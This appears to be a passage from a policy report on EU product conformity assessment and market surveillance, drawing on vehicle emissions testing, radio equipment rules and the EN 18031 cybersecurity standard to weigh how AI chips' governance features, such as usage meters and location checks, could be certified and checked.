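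The approval rules and market checks don't cover tampering by owners, which they leave to national law. Some drivers remove the particulate filter to avoid maintenance costs or improve performance, and their cars can then produce 20 to 50 times as much soot. This gap would be a major one in a similar regulation for AI chips, because their owners may have more to gain from tampering than the maker does.

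### What the new checks have found

The Commission ran its own tests in 2023 and found no violations in the standard laboratory and road tests of exhaust emissions, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024). One vehicle failed a durability test. Some petrol cars produced a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, and one diesel produced relatively high NOx at high altitude. In every case, the cause was a control strategy that a national authority had checked and, in principle, approved.

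These results suggest that newer cars do much better than Volkswagen's did, at least in the official tests. But the European Court of Auditors had warned that makers might optimise cars for the new road test, which doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C. The high emissions the Joint Research Centre found show that disclosure helps only if the authority is willing to reject a poor justification.

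Germany does far more than the minimum. KBA's *Marktüberwachungsbericht 2023* (2024) counts 552 checks of vehicles, parts and other equipment in 2023, of which 191, or 35%, led to objections. Manufacturers' own defect reports accounted for 140 of the objections and other checks for 51. This suggests that a duty to report defects can reveal more problems than an authority's own tests, though the totals include products such as child seats and wheels, so they don't measure cheating on emissions. KBA can also start proceedings to ban a car from the road if its owner ignores repeated recall letters. A chip regulator would need a similar power over owners who refuse corrected firmware.

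It is hard to say how well the regulation works across the EU. Member states had until 1 September 2025 to report to the Commission on how they were applying it. When Teffer (2026), a journalist, requested the reports the following year, he found that only three countries had sent one.

### Firmware that recognises a test bench

Firmware could detect differences between a laboratory bench and a data centre. The laboratory might test one chip or a small group, while a customer links thousands. The laboratory's reference workloads might use the same matrix sizes every time. The chips it tests are also usually new, so firmware could count correctly for the first 1,000 hours, about six weeks of continuous use, and then undercount. A chip company might do this to win customers who wanted to stay below a legal threshold.

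Assessors have at least four defences, and each one misses some kinds of cheating.

| Defence | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests on chips bought on the market | Specimens that the maker prepared specially for the assessor | Firmware that detects the test, even if every chip sold has it |
| Varied test conditions | Firmware that looks for a familiar workload or a small group of chips | A trigger that nobody thought to vary, such as the chip's age |
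| Source code access | Instructions that change the feature's behaviour in certain conditions | A disguised trigger, or different code in the chips sold |
| Reproducible builds matched to attested firmware | Chips that run anything except the code the assessor read | Cheating in the approved code, the circuits or settings outside the fingerprint |

Buying cars on the market would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen, because an ordinary car from a dealer would have passed the laboratory test. Varying the test conditions would have been more likely to work. KBA now changes the temperature and driving pattern between tests, partly so that manufacturers can't predict them. DVSA, the British vehicle agency, repeated a standard cold-start test with a warm engine, according to its report *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*. One of DVSA's test programmes aims partly to find controls that respond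 to the test itself, according to its specification.

To test a usage meter, the assessor could use old and new chips, link them in large groups, and hide reference workloads inside real training jobs. The most realistic place to do this is a customer's data centre. But if the customer also wants low readings, it could change a setting whenever inspectors visit to make the meter accurate. So inspectors would need to choose the chips and start the workload before anyone could change the chips' settings.

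Reading the source code could reveal a trigger that no test set off. But chip firmware also has good reasons to respond to its surroundings, such as by slowing the chip when it overheats. A rule modelled on the one for cars would make the company declare and explain every condition that changes how the meter or lock behaves. An assessor who found an undeclared condition could then refuse the certificate without proving fraud.

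The assessor also has to know that the chips sold run the code it read. It can compare fingerprints, as described for the breast implants, if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. The fingerprint should also cover the settings, because the company could otherwise put the trigger there.

This comparison alone would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because it would have confirmed that every car ran the approved software, which included the defeat device. Inspectors should therefore read the code as well as match the build, and run varied tests to check for anything the readers overlooked.

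### When 299 checks are enough

As with the breast implants, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one altered chip if a share p are altered. That chance reaches 95% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1%, this gives 298.1, so the inspectors need 299 checks. They need only 29 if 10% of the chips are altered.

The number of chips sold hardly affects the chance of finding an altered one, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A rule that ties checks to sales, like the one for cars, would therefore work badly for chips. At one check per 40,000 units, a design that sold 500,000 would get 13 checks, which have only a 12% chance of finding an altered chip if p is 1%. The company would have to sell about 12 million chips before the rule required 299 checks. A fixed minimum number of checks for each chip design would be better.

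The formula assumes that the test detects every altered unit. In the Volkswagen models with a defeat device, the share of altered cars (p) was effectively 100%, so one car was enough with the right test, but no number of standard laboratory tests would have revealed the device. If a test detects an altered chip only one time in ten, independently for each chip, inspectors need about 3,000 checks instead of 299. If the altered chips run identical firmware, however, the test would probably detect all of them or none, and extra checks would not help.

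It also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be in the sample. Suppose the chips are spread evenly over 500 data centres, and every chip is altered in five of them and none in the rest. The share of altered chips is still 1%. If inspectors save on travel by visiting 20 randomly chosen sites and checking 15 chips at each, they make 300 checks but have only about a 19% chance of visiting at least one of the five sites. They could raise the chance of finding an altered chip to 95% by drawing the 300 chips at random from the whole register, but would then have to visit more than 200 sites or check the chips remotely.

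An owner can also keep altered chips out of a properly random sample. If inspectors draw 299 chips from the register, they should expect about three altered ones at p = 1%. The owner might say those three are away for repair and offer others. Inspectors who accept the replacements will find nothing wrong, however many chips they check. They should instead count each missing chip as a failed check until someone finds it. If 2% of chips are normally out of service, that adds about six to the three altered ones, and tracing nine chips is manageable.

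Chips missing from the register can't enter the sample. To find out whether any are missing, inspectors would have to compare the register with the number of working chips that left the factory.

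## Self-declared radio equipment and the authorities that check it

Volkswagen had to have its cars tested before it could sell them, but most products with a CE mark go on sale without any outside assessment. The Radio Equipment Directive, an EU law on products such as phones, routers and drones, uses both self-declaration and notified bodies. It wouldn't cover a typical AI accelerator, which has no radio, but it gives some idea of how self-declaration works when authorities check few of the products.

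### When a manufacturer can sign for itself

Under the directive, radio equipment must be safe, not disturb other electronics, and use the radio spectrum efficiently. The Commission can activate extra requirements for particular types of equipment, such as cybersecurity for devices that connect to the internet.

A manufacturer can always self-declare compliance with the safety and electrical interference requirements. It can self-declare compliance with the spectrum use requirement and the extra requirements only if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, under modules B and C or module H. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for its class I products.

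Nobody confirms before the sale that the manufacturer applied the standards in full. A company that misreads a standard may not realise it needs a notified body, and a dishonest company can cite a standard it never tested against.

One of the extra requirements is that a smartphone contacting the emergency services must be able to receive and pass on Wi-Fi data and satellite positioning data, including from Galileo. Without a harmonised standard, manufacturers must have a notified body assess this feature, according to the European Commission (2024). So EU law already gives notified bodies a location feature to assess, though a much easier one than a location check on an exported chip, because someone calling an ambulance wants the phone to report the right place.

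### The restrictions on EN 18031

Since 1 August 2025, most radio equipment that connects to the internet has had to meet cybersecurity requirements. Depending on what it does, it must avoid harming networks, protect personal data, or protect users against fraud when they transfer money. The three parts of the European standard EN 18031 each cover one of these requirements, in that order.

The Commission cited EN 18031 in the Official Journal in January 2025, about six months before the rules took effect, but with restrictions. In some situations, a product that follows the standard still gets no presumption of conformity, so its manufacturer has to use a notified body.

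| Part of EN 18031 | Where following the standard isn't enough | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The user can choose not to set a password | A security camera that works without one |
| Part 2, on personal data | The access controls of a toy or childcare product don't ensure that parents are in control | A baby monitor |
| Part 3, on fraud | The product handles money, and its maker relies on the standard's criteria for secure updates | A payment terminal |

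The camera's manufacturer can avoid hiring a notified body by making the password compulsory, so the restriction is partly an incentive to choose a safer design. A future standard for AI chips could create a similar incentive. It might allow self-declaration for chips that block old firmware but require an outside assessment for chips that let their owners go back to an earlier version.

It also shows that the Commission can deal with a weak clause without rejecting the whole standard. But the Commission had to notice the weakness first, and it could see from the text alone that an optional password was a bad idea. The harmonics that disrupted electricity meters were harder to spot by reading a standard. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to replace these radio rules in December 2027.

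### What joint campaigns find

National authorities regularly run joint campaigns on one type of product. They tend to choose products they already suspect, so a bad result doesn't mean that most radio equipment breaks the rules. In 2009, for example, 14 authorities examined low-power FM transmitters, small devices that play music through a nearby radio. They chose these because earlier results from 11 authorities had shown that only 22% complied, according to *R&TTE Market surveillance campaign IV* by ADCO R&TTE, the group in which the authorities for radio equipment coordinated their work.

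Faults in the paperwork also need separating from faults in the product. A missing address on the packaging makes a manufacturer harder to trace, but the device may work perfectly. In 2012, authorities enforcing the directive that preceded today's recorded these results:

| What authorities checked | Products checked | Products that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical safety and health | 465 | 189 | 41% |
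| Interference with other electronics | 647 | 47 | 7% |
| Use of the radio spectrum | 1,077 | 305 | 28% |
| Technical documents as a whole | 868 | 327 | 38% |

The rows cover different groups of products, so the percentages can't be added together. But they suggest that the problems went well beyond paperwork. Such a law exists mainly to control radio performance, and more than a quarter of the devices measured for it failed, though authorities had probably picked many of them because they looked suspicious.

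In later campaigns on drones, the authorities considered the rate of non-compliance too high and found that remote controls tended to do worse than the aircraft, according to ADCO R&TTE's *7th joint cross-border R&TTE market surveillance campaign (2015) on RPAS* (2015).

Campaigns on ordinary electrical products distinguish more clearly between technical and administrative failures. These products fall under a separate law on interference, which lets every manufacturer self-declare. In 2019 and 2020, 11 authorities assessed 97 LED lighting products. Three-quarters had no problem with interference, but only 40% complied overall (EMC ADCO, *12th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2020*, 2020). If every product went through the interference test, at least 35% of them must have failed only on something else, most likely the paperwork. In a later campaign covering 62 microwave ovens, 79% had no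 interference problem, 73% met the administrative rules and 61% complied overall (Obelis, *EMC ADCO publishes its market surveillance report on microwave ovens*).

A company like Nvidia would probably have better paperwork than an importer of cheap lamps, because it has lawyers and a brand to protect. But Volkswagen also had its paperwork in order while it was cheating on emissions tests, and good paperwork is little evidence that Nvidia's location feature would resist an attack.

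### How many products authorities can check

*European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. With about 450 million people in the EU, that is roughly 46,000 products a year, across everything from toys to machinery. Ashton cites a Commission report that calls market surveillance "insufficient" and national performance uneven.

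Online shopping has made this much harder. Non-EU sellers sent 1.4 billion low-value parcels into the EU in 2022, 4.6 billion in 2024 and about 5.8 billion in 2025. Customs officers checked 203 of every million imports in 2022 but only 82 in 2024. If total imports grew as fast as these parcels, they more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the number of checks rose by only about a third.

From April to June 2025, customs and surveillance authorities checked toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and that 84% of those tested in a laboratory were dangerous. The authorities presumably sent the worst-looking products to the laboratory, so the 84% reflects how well they choose more than how dangerous toys are in general.

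Removing a product doesn't always keep it off the market. Ashton reports that in another check of online listings, products reappeared in six cases after a very large marketplace had taken them down. Sellers can open new listings, but this is one problem that wouldn't arise with AI chips.

Laboratory capacity limits what authorities can do with the products they collect. Joint testing helps because countries share the cost and the results. The 2025 round of the EU's joint programme evaluated 11 product types, including radio-controlled toys, according to the press release *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference*. The EU's main law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, also lets the Commission designate testing facilities to work for authorities across the Union. A laboratory for AI chips would be an obvious candidate for this, since it would make little sense for 27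 countries to each buy the same equipment for extracting keys.

It is less clear what has held enforcement back since that regulation took effect in 2021. The Commission planned to evaluate the regulation before revising it, but then made the evaluation part of the revision, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, did its own evaluation and concluded in April 2026 that the problems came from enforcement, not the rules. If that is right, giving authorities new powers over AI chips would achieve little without money and specialists.

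### Whether outside assessment produces better products

The law sends riskier and less standardised products to notified bodies, so comparing their failure rate with that of self-declared products wouldn't show whether review by a notified body improves compliance.

Suppose 40% of payment terminals and 10% of wireless speakers would have a serious fault without outside assessment. A notified body assesses only the terminals and finds half of the faults, which the makers then fix. A survey would then find faults in 20% of the terminals and 10% of the speakers. The terminals would look twice as bad as the speakers, even though the assessment had halved their faults.

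The bias can also go the other way. Some manufacturers pay for an outside assessment they don't need, perhaps because a large customer asks for it. If these are the more careful companies anyway, their products will look better even if the assessor contributed nothing.

A third difficulty is that some sellers ignore the rules. In coordinated checks in 2025 on products bought online from outside the EU, 65% of cosmetics and 60% of personal protective equipment failed, according to Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*. Cosmetics don't need a notified body, while protective equipment does unless it is in the lowest risk category. The five-point gap doesn't show how much notified bodies reduce failures, because some of the failed equipment was probably in that category, and a notified body may never have assessed some of the rest. Unless somebody checks, a seller can print a CE mark on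 a product without getting the outside assessment it requires.

The better evidence comes from outside EU product law. The experiment in Gujarat showed that changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked changed both their reports and the factories' pollution. But it compared two kinds of outside audit, not an outside audit with self-declaration. The tests of lamps and ovens show that around three-quarters or more of self-declared products can pass a technical test even when authorities choose a troublesome category, but there is no comparable group of lamps that a notified body assessed. This evidence doesn't justify much confidence that assessment by a notified body works better than self-declaration, or that it doesn't.

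The EN 18031 restrictions make a better study possible. Two cameras may be almost identical except that one lets its user skip the password, and only that one needs a notified body. Authorities could buy a few hundred of each kind and test their other security functions, such as updates and the encryption of video. If the assessed cameras did clearly better, the notified bodies would probably be part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that redesign a product to avoid an assessment may differ from those that accept one.

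A randomised trial would be more convincing. The law could require notified bodies to assess a randomly chosen tenth of the products that companies would otherwise self-declare, and authorities could later test samples from both groups. A trial of AI chips alone couldn't settle the question, because with perhaps a dozen new designs a year, the results would mostly reflect chance. Regulators would have to extrapolate from products that companies release in much larger numbers.

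### Cost, delay and deterrence

The main attraction of self-declaration is speed, because the manufacturer still has to test the product and write the technical file but doesn't have to wait for a notified body. For an AI chip, the wait would matter far more than the fee. If 500,000 chips were sold over a year at $30,000 each, as assumed earlier, and a tenth went to buyers in the EU, each month of delay would postpone about $125 million of EU sales. That is around 40 times the assumed $3 million for an assessment. Most of those sales might still happen later, but some buyers would choose a competitor or build their data centre elsewhere.

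Companies could reduce the delay by giving the assessor early samples and finished parts of the design, as long as the assessor later confirmed that the final chip matched them. But a circuit flaw found in the last month before launch would still mean either delaying the launch or certifying a chip known to be weak.

Outside assessment can also stop a bad product before anyone buys it. Self-declaration relies on the chance of a later check and the size of the penalty, and both may be too small for cheap imports. Romania's telecoms regulator, ANCOM, reported that in spring 2025 it carried out 720 checks, mainly on small shops that sell radio equipment made in Asia, and imposed 511 fines totalling 1,598,500 lei. The average fine was about 3,100 lei, or a little over €600. A shopkeeper would notice a fine of that size, but the manufacturer might never hear of it.

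A chip designer, by contrast, can't disappear and open a new online listing, and even a month-long ban on selling its main product in the EU would cost it more than almost any saving from a careless assessment. The penalty could therefore deter careless assessments even if the chance of detection were modest. But few surveillance authorities could now test whether a key is easy to extract, so the chance of detecting that fault might be close to zero.

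### What the European Product Act would change

Manufacturers and consumer groups both want stronger market surveillance. Mondaca Gherardelli (2026), writing for the manufacturers' association Orgalim, says the EU's system is "still not working as it should". The consumer organisation BEUC, in its checklist *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), complains of unsafe and counterfeit goods that also expose honest European businesses to unfair competition.

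The Commission has proposed the standards part of the package, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, and allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being developed. The Commission estimates that the average time to develop a standard would fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

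Faster standards would reduce notified bodies' work under laws like the Radio Equipment Directive, because more manufacturers could declare their own products compliant. Four years is still about four generations of AI chips, so a standard would have to describe tests that apply to any chip with a given feature and leave the details of particular attacks to a document that experts could update every few months. The proposal would also help here by letting other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

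The Commission could also write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". Under a separate deal of June 2026, it may skip asking the standards organisations first only as a last resort, and the power expires after 48 months. Ashton thinks the Commission could conceivably try to make a similar power a standard part of product law. That could be useful for chip features if industry had no interest in writing a demanding standard.

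The rest of the package covers the general product framework and market surveillance. Tanti, who describes the draft that Euronews obtained in September, reported that the Commission expected to present it on 6 October. Besides more centralised enforcement, the draft included these changes:

- someone established in the EU would be legally responsible for every imported product
- online marketplaces would have to check for a digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's identity and compliance, or another record that identifies the manufacturer
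- importers would pay a lower surveillance fee for goods in bulk than for single parcels.

The draft's priorities mostly reflect cheap parcels, not products like AI chips. A passport could still be useful for a chip by listing the certificate, the serial number and the fingerprints of the approved firmware, so that a buyer of used chips could see whether someone had installed an unapproved version. But the surveillance fee would need a different basis. Chips arrive in bulk, so the lower rate would apply, even though testing one chip design properly could cost more than testing hundreds of toys.

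It is unclear how far the revision will address differences in how notified bodies work. The European Commission says an evaluation of the general framework found inconsistent conformity checks, and its public consultation included a section on the bodies. The evaluation also noted that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first goes on sale, although repair and recycling can affect compliance later. Firmware updates can do the same, so rules written for refurbished products could be relevant to chips.

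There is fairly broad support for an EU authority alongside the national ones. France has called for one, and Orgalim and BusinessEurope, another industry association, support an authority that doesn't take over all the national authorities' work. In October the TÜV-Verband asked for an EU agency for product compliance, arguing that common rules also need common enforcement. Orgalim suggests that an EU authority could check products for businesses, since national authorities now concentrate on products for consumers. The products for businesses would include AI accelerators.

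### Surveillance of AI chips

Authorities could investigate every AI chip design on the European market, because only about a dozen new ones appear each year. They could never do this with toys. Every chip has a serial number, and the designer usually knows who bought the first large batches. Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Twenty chips at $30,000 each would cost $600,000, which is a large sum for most authorities, though not for an EU agency. Member states can let authorities recover their costs from a company whose product is found not to comply.

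Authorities that secretly bought chips to test would miss special firmware made for one large customer, since they couldn't easily pose as a cloud company ordering 50,000 chips. They would need wider powers of entry than they have now to test chips in customers' data centres.

Legislators would also have to specify explicitly what harm the authority is meant to prevent. Surveillance authorities act most forcefully against products that present a risk, which usually means a risk to health, safety or another interest protected by law. A chip whose location check fails doesn't injure anyone. Orgalim wants the definition of risk to cover economic harm from non-compliance, mainly to protect manufacturers from unfair competition. Legislators could similarly name the purpose of a governance feature in the law.

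Distance is the larger problem. A European authority could buy a chip in Germany, find that its key was easy to extract, and stop further sales in the EU. If the company sold the same design in Malaysia, it would probably offer customers there the same repair as in the EU. But the authority couldn't recall those chips, make their owners install the repair, or find out whether anyone had copied the keys. Under self-declaration, the first serious test would come only after such chips had been shipped to countries where European authorities have no power over them.

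This makes a mixed arrangement more sensible than one route for everything. A company can correct a faulty counting rule or an inaccurate signing time with new firmware, at least on chips whose owners cooperate, so it could declare those functions itself and face random checks afterwards. Nobody can add stronger key storage or a missing connection between the lock and the computing circuits to an installed chip, so an outside assessor should examine those parts before the first sale, even if that delays the launch.
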